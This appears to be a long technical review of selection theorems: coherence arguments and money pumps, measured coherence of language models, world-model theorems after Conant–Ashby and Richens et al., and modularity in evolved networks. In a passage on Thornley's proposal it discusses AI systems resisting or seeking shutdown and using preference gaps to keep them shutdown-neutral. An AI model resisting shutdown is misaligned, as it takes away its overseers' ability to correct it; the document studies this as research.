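Thornley replied that the contract improves on a poor decision rule, under which the committee refuses any exchange that a member dislikes, even if the next exchange would leave everyone better off. He proposed instead the *Caprice Rule*: reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can later trade anchovy for pepperoni, they will accept the anchovy,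 and so get the benefit of the contract while keeping the gaps in their preferences.

Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which offers are coming. John and David may have to decide about the anchovy without knowing whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. This is a fair criticism of arguments that use small decision trees. However, a tree can include chance events, and Thornley's general point does not depend on the tree being small.

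Thornley also argued that a designer cannot always reduce mistakes by filling a gap. Suppose a shortsighted agent chooses A over B with probability p. In half of the situations it will meet, choosing B would have led to A+, which makes A the mistake. In the other half, choosing A would have led to B+, which makes B the mistake. Its chance of a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first kind of situation comes up 60% of the time, the designer can reduce the chance to 40% by making the agent always choose B. Whether completing the preferences helps therefore depends on the environment class, and specifically on whether it favours one side of the gap.

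The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down. An AI with complete preferences would avoid both resisting and seeking shutdown only if it valued running for a short time and for a long time exactly equally, and any small change in what it could achieve would upset that balance. A gap would be less sensitive to such changes. But Thornley conceded that an agent usually has less reason to keep a gap than to keep a preference. Losing a preference for x over y would lead to choices the agent now dislikes, whereas an agent with a gap between x and y finds either choice acceptable.

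Financial markets offer a rough check. If contracts reliably turned groups of traders into a single maximiser, markets should behave as if they had one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most economists think markets don't, and suggest that somebody could then earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. That may be right, but the contracts still seem to be missing after centuries of finance, which suggests that disagreement and the cost of bargaining can prevent them from being made for a long time.

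### Coherent about what?

Even if every capable agent maximised expected utility, we could predict little about its behaviour without some restriction on what its utility function is about. Shah made this point in 2018. A utility function over whole histories of the world can fit any behaviour. For example, a twitching robot perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. A rock is a perfect maximiser in the same way, but neither is pursuing a goal in the world in the sense that worries people.

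Carol's trades can be defended in the same way. If she enjoys exchanging drinks and thinks the pleasure is worth a cent each time, she is buying entertainment from the stallholder. Her three cents count as a loss only if we assume that she cares about the drinks and the money but not about the sequence of exchanges. Shah therefore thinks coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Thornley's rule-following agent raises a related problem. It refuses A because of what it turned down earlier, so a utility function over histories could describe its choices, but that function would predict little that the rule doesn't.

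Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah. She defined a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argued that coherence arguments do show a pressure towards being such an agent. This is easiest to accept for an agent that already wants things in the world. If it wants to build houses but keeps spending resources to undo its own work, both the agent and the people who trained it have a reason to stop this behaviour. The pressure would not affect an agent with no such wants.

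Wentworth admits that the existing theorems fit real agents badly. He told a reader of his 2021 proposal that the theorems' implicit assumptions have "major problems", and that these are the main reason the theorems fail for humans. The theorems usually assume that the agent has no internal state that affects its preferences, whereas people have moods, habits and memories. Agents trained to play games often have internal state too. The theorems also define utility only for outcomes on which the agent can bet. This excludes things people may care about but couldn't settle a bet on, such as whether a friend is really happy.

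Wentworth still wants theorems of this kind because they could give content to claims that are otherwise empty. In a comment under his post on what selection theorems to expect, he said he wants to know in what sense *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. Utility functions over histories can't answer that, because they can describe the behaviour of both equally well.

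### How coherent language models are

Language models give researchers a way to look for Carol's and Dan's mistakes in real systems. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this for preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 outcomes in short texts and asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with the order reversed in some questions to offset any habit of picking the first. They then fitted a utility function with some noise in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

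Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the model should choose the first outcome about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles like Carol's among sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. The largest models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes than smaller models did. Some of the resulting preferences were worrying. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

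These results are good evidence against frequent cycles in answers to questions of this kind. They are weaker evidence of completeness, because the models had to pick one of two options. A model with a gap between the egg and the album would still pick one, perhaps each half the time, and so would an indifferent model. A researcher could tell the two models apart by adding the dollar. Suppose a model chooses A+ over A 95% of the time and splits evenly between A and B. If all three options have the same spread, the fitted utility function predicts that the model will also choose A+ over B 95% of the time. If the model instead splits evenly between A+ and B, it has a gap.

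The answers may also not show stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about values can change a great deal with the format of the question. Averaging over two orders of presentation removes the effect of order but not the other effects of format. And a model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may not act on that ranking when given a task.

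In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how much a trader could make by betting against the answers, as the bookmaker did with Dan. Models that allowed less profit also tended to forecast real events more accurately. This gives developers a reason to prefer coherent forecasters, though the link is a correlation. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance could avoid many Dutch books and still forecast badly.

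*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, uses the word "incoherence" for something else. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided their errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and *variance*, the part that changes. Incoherence is the share due to variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but less coherent in others, particularly on hard tasks. Hägele and colleagues took these results as a reason to expect that failures of advanced AI may sometimes look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

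The measure is the ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. The measure also doesn't detect money pumps. Carol makes the same cycle of trades every time, so her error is all bias and she scores as perfectly coherent.

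## World-model theorems: from competence to what an agent must contain

World-model theorems concern an agent's knowledge, whereas coherence theorems concern its preferences. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them. World-model theorems are attempts to prove that a capable enough agent must have a model. The best of them prove a slightly different claim, that anyone who can ask such an agent enough questions can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

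### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that holds some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

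Suppose a gardener checks the weather each morning and sets the heater in her greenhouse. If the greenhouse is at 20°C on 60% of days and 23°C on the rest, the entropy of its temperature is 0.97 bits. If she changes her settings so that the split is 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. She can always reduce it by moving days from a less common temperature to a more common one, so a gardener who has minimized it always gets the same temperature in the same weather. Two settings may still give that temperature, but the simplest gardener uses only one of them, so her setting depends only on the weather.

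*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem concisely: the simplest optimal regulator must be a *homomorphic image* of the system, meaning that each state of the system corresponds to one action, though several states may share an action. Conant and Ashby called such an image a model.

But all the states may share one action. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the simplest good gardener always leaves the heater on the same setting. That setting counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model.

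The title of the 1970 paper also overstates the theorem, which covers only the simplest good regulators and assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the 1970 paper has inspired many people but that its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

### Two repairs

In 2021 Wentworth changed the problem so that a constant would no longer be enough. In his version, the gardener reads her instruments in the morning and writes a note. She later learns which plants she has to look after and uses the note to choose the settings. She wants good results from the shortest possible note. If the plants she might be given have varied enough needs, the note needs to distinguish two sets of readings exactly when they imply different probabilities for the weather. The best notes therefore correspond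 one to one with the probabilities she ought to have after seeing her instruments.

Wentworth's result depends mostly on the variety of later tasks, which the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that there is a note, so it shows what a separate memory of this kind must hold but can't establish that an agent has one. A one-to-one correspondence also allows the note to be in any code, so someone who read it might not recognise it as a set of probabilities.

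In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues dropped the assumption that the regulator sees everything. They proved that an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates as information comes in. This includes the gardener with the constant setting, because the beliefs can be trivial. The model is part of a description of the regulator that the observer may choose to adopt, which makes the theorem more general but much less informative about what is inside the regulator.

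### Changed environments and new goals

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that includes which things affect which. Suppose a warning lamp lights whenever a machine overheats. A robot that knows only how often heat and light occur together can plan using that knowledge while the wiring stays the same. But if somebody removes the bulb, the robot may conclude that the machine has cooled down, because it doesn't know that the heat causes the light.

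The 2025 theorem, which Richens and Everitt proved with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The agent needs strictly less knowledge for this. The robot can pursue any goal in its own workshop if it knows what its actions will do, even if it has the causal relation between lamp and heat backwards.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their errors.

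The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, or to take a particular action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of such goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the number of items in the list. A *composite goal* is a set of sequential goals, of which the agent must achieve at least one, and its depth is that of the longest. For example, a maintenance robot that must either carry out ten repair steps in order or find an engineer and raise the alarm has a composite goal of depth ten.

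Richens and colleagues describe an agent's competence with two numbers, a depth n and a failure rate δ. The agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible policy succeeds)

on every composite goal of depth n or less. The failure rate is thus a ceiling on the agent's regret. Suppose finding the engineer works 80% of the time and attempting the repair works 50% of the time. A robot with δ = 0.25 has to succeed at least 60% of the time, so it must go for the engineer. Someone who knows how competent the robot is, but not the odds, learns something from seeing it set off. The chance of finding the engineer must be at least three quarters of the chance of a successful repair.

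This requirement is a selection criterion that doesn't specify a mechanism. The theorem applies to any agent that meets the requirement, whatever its design or training, and doesn't assume that the agent has coherent preferences.

### How bets reveal a probability

The proof turns one uncertain event into a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to infer this probability from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left, push the door ten times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times. Or it can turn right, push the door ten times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The first turn doesn't affect the door and only commits the robot to one side of the bet.

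| k | Chance of at most k openings (turn left) | Chance of more than k openings (turn right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent turns right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. The observer subtracts a half from the value of k at which the agent switches and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 2.5/10, or 0.25. With 100 pushes, the agent would switch at 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. The observer needs only the robot's first move for each value of k and never has to watch it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole environment.

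An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.5, it can take the less likely side of a bet if that side is at least half as likely to win as the other. In the table, this lets it choose either side when k is 2 or 3, but it must take the likelier side at every other k. It must therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate will be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

For N tries and any failure rate below 1, the switching point k* has to satisfy

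P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ),

where X is the number of successes. Both conditions keep k* out of the tails of the distribution. A standard inequality limits how much probability can lie more than t standard deviations above or below the average to 1/(1 + t²), so k* can be at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average, NP. One standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). Each try adds two items to the goal, getting to the door to push it and seeing what happens, and the first turn adds one more, so N tries make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N and substituting gives the bound in the theorem:

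error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. If δ is 0.5 instead, it rises to √(0.5/25), or 0.14. The table shows the bound for greater depths and higher failure rates, again with P = 0.5.

| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

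An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one at depth 501 still reveals the probability to within 0.10. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that sometimes achieves long-horizon goals must have learned an accurate model, even if it usually fails. For agents that rarely fail, they also derive a tighter estimate, whose error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0 is about 0.02, twice the probability. A very good agent might therefore treat such an event as impossible, which is an important gap if the event is an accident.

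The proof uses a separate set of about N bets for each transition, rather than every goal of depth n. Richens and colleagues call these bets simple, and each is easy to describe in words. But writing a bet about 25 tries as a composite goal requires listing every possible order of successes and failures, of which there are more than 33 million. An agent that is competent in the ordinary sense may never have met a task like this, yet the inference to a world model depends on its doing well on such tasks or on others that are equally revealing.

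### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless at n = 1, and the second theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that a better proof wouldn't help. It covers agents that are optimal for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action, such as being in one of a certain set of states at the next step. No one can infer any limit on an individual transition probability from such an agent's choices.

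This is because these goals require the agent only to rank its actions. If a robot's goal is to have a door open at the next step, and the left door is more likely to open than the right one, it should push the left one. Its choice is the same whether the chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Nayebi connects this to the good regulator theorem, where constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail on tasks that require several coordinated steps.

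Agents with only immediate goals can therefore do without a model of this kind. The theorem gives no reason to expect one in them, so Brooks's view may still hold for such agents.

### Recovering a model from a flawed agent

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount of experience. Then they estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

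They used a simplified kind of bet. In the case of the sticky door, the robot would choose between having the door stay shut ten times in a row and having it open k times in a row. At P = 0.3, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 2.8%. Two openings in a row have a probability of 9% and three have 2.7%, so a perfect agent switches to the ten failures at k = 3. The observer then solves

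P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10,

which gives 0.28.

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50. With 500 steps, the error was much higher, at 0.171 and 0.157 for the same depths. Low average regret seemed to be enough for the method to work, at least in this small environment.

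The errors hardly fell beyond a depth of about 100, most likely because the agents' own probability estimates were wrong. An agent that takes 10,000 steps tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries, it will be off by about 0.03 on average, close to the error of 0.031 that remained at the greatest depths.

Each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it. The method didn't have access to that model, so the result is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. But because all the agents were designed to learn a model, the result isn't evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

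### Agents that act at random

The original proof assumes a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice given the same situation and goal. Many modern training methods instead produce agents that choose at random from a distribution over actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, but with a lower limit on the failure rate and a looser bound.

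A coin shows why the limit is necessary. Suppose a robot decides every bet about the sticky door by tossing one. It wins half the time, and no agent can win more than always, so its failure rate on these bets is at most 0.5. Yet its choices contain no information about the door. A deterministic agent can't hide its ignorance this way, because it has to commit itself to one side of each bet. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. Above a certain gap between the two sides of a bet, the agent must then choose the likelier side more often than not, and the observer can look for the point where its majority choice changes. For N tries, the error is at most

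√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With P = 0.5 and 25 tries, this gives 0.18 at δ = 0 and 0.28 at δ = 0.4. For a deterministic agent, the figures are 0.10 and 0.13. As δ approaches 0.5, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears, as it must when an agent could do as well by flipping a coin.

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent has to master. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, but he showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and their number grows only exponentially. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. He also extended the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe.

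### Agents that are good on average

A ceiling on the failure rate for every goal is a harsh requirement, since one hopeless task is enough to break it. Nayebi replaced it with an average over all the bets. His argument begins with a single bet in which the two sides have probabilities adding up to 1. The *margin* m is the distance of either probability from one half. If the agent chooses the worse side a fraction w of the time, its regret is

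w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

At a margin of 0.25, one side wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that always chose correctly would win 75% of the time, and each percentage point of wrong choices lowers its win rate by half a point. Its regret is therefore two thirds of w, the share of its choices that are wrong. If its regret is 0.05, at most 7.5% of its choices can be wrong. At a margin of 0.05, the same regret would allow 27.5% to be wrong, because choosing the wrong side of a nearly even bet lowers the win rate only slightly. An agent with low regret must therefore be right about the clear cases, and its choices in those cases are enough to estimate the probability roughly.

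To estimate P, Nayebi adds up how often the agent bets on "more than k" across all values of k, instead of looking for a single switch. If the agent has an average regret of r, the average error over all transitions is at most

t/√N + r(1 + 2γ)/(4γ) + a term that shrinks as 1/N,

where t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)] and γ is the smallest margin that counts as clear. With γ = 0.25, r = 0.05 and 2,500 tries, the first two terms come to 0.035 and 0.075, or 0.11 in all. More tries reduce only the first term. In the original theorem, by contrast, any fixed failure rate below 1 allows the error to go to zero as the depth grows.

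The conclusion is weaker because the premise is weaker. An agent with low average regret may still be hopeless at a few kinds of bet, however long they are, and the observer will learn nothing about the transitions involved. The conclusion also holds only on average, so a few important estimates may be badly wrong even if most are excellent.

Nayebi's results also show a limit on the kind of knowledge an observer can recover. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons, and a lamp lights half the time whichever it presses. In one workshop, a hidden coin flip decides whether the lamp will light, and the buttons do nothing. In another, the coin flip decides which button works. The robot can act perfectly in both while knowing only that each button gives an even chance. If it presses one button and the lamp lights, pressing the other would also have lit the lamp in the first workshop, but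 not in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both workshops, so they can't determine what the other button would have done.

When the agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden workings can lead to the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so the observer can't recover them in general. Nayebi instead tests the agent's predictions about what it will observe. He applies the betting argument to these predictions to prove that competent agents must remember certain differences between past situations.

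Nayebi derives further conclusions from how the tasks are arranged. If the tests fall into separate blocks, low regret selects for *informational modularity*, meaning that the information the agent keeps is divided in a corresponding way. If the agent faces a mixture of regimes, it must have some internal state that tracks which one it is in. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to basic components of emotion. These results come closer to the structural constraints that Wentworth wanted. However, the modularity theorem is about information, so an agent could satisfy it without having a separate physical part for each block. The theorem also assumes the block structure, so anyone using it to predict modules in a real system first has to show that the system's tasks come in blocks.

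### When small failures compound

In *World Models in Pieces* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues question whether any realistic agent could keep the same failure rate as its goals get longer. They consider an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible performance on some goal and must achieve that goal repeatedly, returning to its starting point each time. If it does 99% as well as the best agent on one attempt, it does 0.99^N as well on N attempts in a row. It is less than half as good after 69 repetitions and less than a tenth as good after 230. The agent's failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 1 if the goal is repeated enough times.

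Their proposition covers non-optimal agents that are deterministic and have no memory, so their actions depend only on the current state and the goal. This is a severe restriction. Such an agent can't turn left at a junction on its first visit and right on its second, so it fails completely on some very short goals. The agents in the original theorem can use their whole history. One of them could in principle fall 1% short on a single goal and be perfect on all the others, including longer versions of that goal, so its failure rate would be 1% at every depth. Still, real agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so the compounding is a reasonable worry about them too.

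None of this refutes the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes an agent whose failure rate is at most δ up to a particular depth n. An imperfect agent can satisfy that assumption for n = 51 but not for n = 5,001. Lu and colleagues undermine the practice of holding δ fixed while n grows, which is how one gets from the theorem to an arbitrarily accurate model.

For instance, suppose an agent's performance relative to the best falls by 1% with each additional try. For P = 0.5, the original bound then becomes

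√( 0.25 / (N · 0.99^N) ).

The bound falls at first, to about 0.083 at 100 tries, because the extra tries supply more information. After that, the growing failure rate outweighs this benefit, and the bound rises to 0.28 at 500 tries. The guarantee for such an agent is therefore strongest at an intermediate depth of questioning.

Lu and colleagues propose giving up on the whole environment and certifying individual transitions. Their bets ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, and for a certified transition the error is at most

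1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

as long as δ is below 0.5. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 100 tries, this gives 0.008, while the original bound gives 0.05. The improvement comes partly from a harder test. If the sticky door opens 30% of the time, exactly 30 openings in 100 pushes have a probability of 8.7% and exactly 31 have 8.4%. An agent with a failure rate of 1% has to get even this choice right.

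The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input. It uses the agent's choices to infer a range in which this probability should lie, and certifies the transition only if the true value falls within that range. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the true value from a simulator, recorded data or direct measurement, and note that the later step of estimating the probability from the agent's choices doesn't use it. The method is therefore a way of auditing an agent in a known environment rather than learning about an unknown one. The filter also accounts for some of the accuracy of the certified estimates, because it removes cases in which the range inferred from the agent's choices excludes the true value.

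In their experiments with 20 states, few transitions passed a strict test. With δ = 0.01, 26% passed at 25 tries and 7.3% at 100. With δ = 0.15, 53.5% passed at 25 tries and 40.2% at 100. They then tried a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck going in circles.

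They make no claim about what the agent knows where certification fails, because an agent can fail from bad planning as well as from a bad model. They also argue that an observer can sometimes invent a false environment in which a failing agent's behaviour would count as competent. In that case, the observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether the agent was a good planner with false beliefs or a bad planner with true ones.

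### What it means for an agent to contain a model

Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy determines the transition probabilities of its real environment. Representation theorems for expected utility, by contrast, assign beliefs to an agent without establishing that they are true. Their title says that general agents *contain* world models, which readers can easily take to mean more than the proof supports.

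An enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal is like the courier who memorises a route for every pair of addresses. Its failure rate is zero, so an observer could use it to recover the environment as precisely as the depth of the goals allowed, even though no part of it predicts anything or compares possible futures.

No real agent could be such a table, because the number of goals grows too fast with depth. A practical system has to produce its choices from something far more compact, and a model with a planner attached is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to think a separate model is plausible in very general agents, but it follows from memory limits, not from any of the theorems. Other compact systems might produce the same choices while mixing information about the world with information about what to do.

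Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their more ambitious conclusion is that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is true if it means that every such agent must acquire the information in a world model. It doesn't follow that developers have to build an explicit model into their systems, because training without one might produce the same information as a by-product.

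The term "world model" adds to the confusion. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of what an action will do, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. Zhu distinguishes a policy, which takes a situation and a task and gives an action, from a predictive model, which takes a situation and an action and gives what happens next. The theorems show that one can calculate a predictive model from a policy, given enough competence and enough questions.

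Researchers might still use that calculation for safety. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans, particularly where people have no good model of their own. Their algorithm would need much more development first, because it examines every pair of states for every action, and a machine with only 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states. If researchers could make it work, the extracted model would be useful for prediction even if the agent had no separate part resembling it.

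Other safeguards need the world model to be a separate part of the agent. To correct a false belief or cut an agent off from certain knowledge, an engineer would have to find where the agent stores the relevant information and establish that its decisions depend on it. The recovery algorithm can't help with that because it uses only the agent's choices.

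## Modules, belief states and grid cells: predicted structures looked for in trained networks

Researchers can study the internal structure of an artificial network more easily than that of a brain, because they can read every connection and record the activity of every unit. They have used this access to test several predictions. Some biologists expected networks to divide into modules if their goals changed in a modular way. A theory of optimal prediction suggests that networks trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence will represent probabilities for things they cannot observe. Some neuroscientists have claimed that networks trained to track their own position will develop units like the grid cells in a rat's brain.

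### Goals that change in parts

A network is *modular* if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Living things are modular on many scales. For example, people have a heart and a liver instead of one organ that does both jobs. Researchers also evolve neural networks on a computer by repeatedly copying the best ones with small random changes, but these networks usually don't become modular.

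In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, the same Alon who studied *E. coli* and lactose, proposed that such simulations lacked the right kind of change. They evolved tiny networks that received an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. When the goal was always to report whether both sides contained a pattern of interest, the networks were not modular. Kashtan and Alon then kept switching between this goal and reporting whether either side contained one, and the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the results. Both goals require recognising patterns on each side and differ only in how the two answers combine, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

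A small example shows how variety can have this effect. Suppose a device should copy a signal x₁ but also receives an irrelevant signal x₂, and its output is ax₁ + bx₂. In one environment the two signals are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 will work, such as 0.3 and 0.7. In another, x₂ is always the opposite of x₁, so any weights with a − b = 1 will work. Only a = 1 and b = 0 work in both, so repeated switching between the two environments should favour losing the unnecessary connection. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple model that can be solved exactly to help explain why modules appear under changing goals and why evolution can be much faster than with a constant goal.

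Biologists looked for the same effect in nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* tested the theory that bacteria from more variable environments should have more modular metabolisms. It found the predicted correlation, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned it. Simulations don't always produce the effect either. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks faced alternating targets, and modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of the target's features mattered to the contest that drove the changes.

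Other explanations don't require goals that change over time. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules evolve when one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different conditions, for instance in different parts of a body. A new pattern is easier to add if changes to it don't disturb the old ones.

### The cost of connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the simpler idea that modules are a by-product of saving on connections. An animal has to grow its nerve connections, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them. Clune and his colleagues used the eight-pixel task with the goal fixed at "both sides". In 50 runs they selected networks only for correct answers. In another 50 they also favoured short connections, but only a quarter of the time.

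They measured modularity with Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If a network has two equally connected groups, half of the connections would lie inside them by chance. If 90% do, Q is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4.

| | Selected for performance only | Selected for performance and low connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
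| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Images the typical network judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, they waited until the networks in both groups were perfect at one goal and then gave them the other.

To explain these results, Clune and his colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many non-modular ones with high connection costs. Selecting only for correct answers therefore doesn't favor modular networks. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

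This is good evidence that connection costs can produce modules even when the goal never changes. Clune and colleagues got similar results with logic problems, and when they counted connections instead of measuring their length. Connection costs also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that doesn't divide into parts because the answer depends on all eight pixels. So we can't safely conclude from modules in a network that its task has matching parts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also led to a hierarchy of modules, while networks without these costs didn't evolve one even for a hierarchical task.

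In simulations by Clune and his colleagues, changing goals also produced modules, consistent with Kashtan and Alon's explanation. At the best rate of change, this worked about as well as connection costs. When the goals changed too slowly, connection costs worked better, and the two together produced the most modularity.

### A failed replication

Wentworth thought modularity was a promising subject for a selection theorem, since it had appeared in simulations but nobody had proved a general result. In 2022 he advised a small team on a project called *Selection Theorems: Modularity*. Its members, who included Callum McDougall and Lucius Bushnaq, wanted to know when any learning system would develop modules. They hoped that an AI's goals might sit in a separate module, where people could find and control them.

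The team first needed to define a modular change of goal. They proposed that a change is modular if some network does well on the old goal, another does well on the new one, and the two differ only inside a single module. A reader noticed that almost any change would qualify. If a network needs only 10% of its parameters for a task, one can call that 10% the module, rewrite it completely for the new goal, and leave the other 90% unchanged.

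They expected selection to favour modules because modules should make searching easier. When the goal changes, a tangled network may have to adjust nearly all of its parameters. If a modular network has to adjust only one module with a tenth of the parameters, the search involves a tenth as many dimensions and should be much faster.

The project's *Introduction* reports that the team then mostly failed to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result with the eight-pixel task. They used evolution, as in the original experiment, but with a simpler way of choosing parents. The networks remained tangled whether the goal was fixed or changing, and altering the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't help. The team had not tried the logic circuits from the 2005 paper, and were still working on a closer replication of the network experiment. But they argued that an effect as general as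 the one Kashtan and Alon proposed shouldn't depend on such details.

They suspected that the trouble came from switching repeatedly between the same two goals. A few tangled networks can probably change from "both sides" to "either side" even more easily than a modular network can, and repeating that switch may favour them. A modular network would have the advantage if each new goal combined familiar parts in a new way. The team proposed testing this by drawing goals at random from a large set and never using the same one twice. Another possible explanation was that their version of evolution couldn't find the modular networks.

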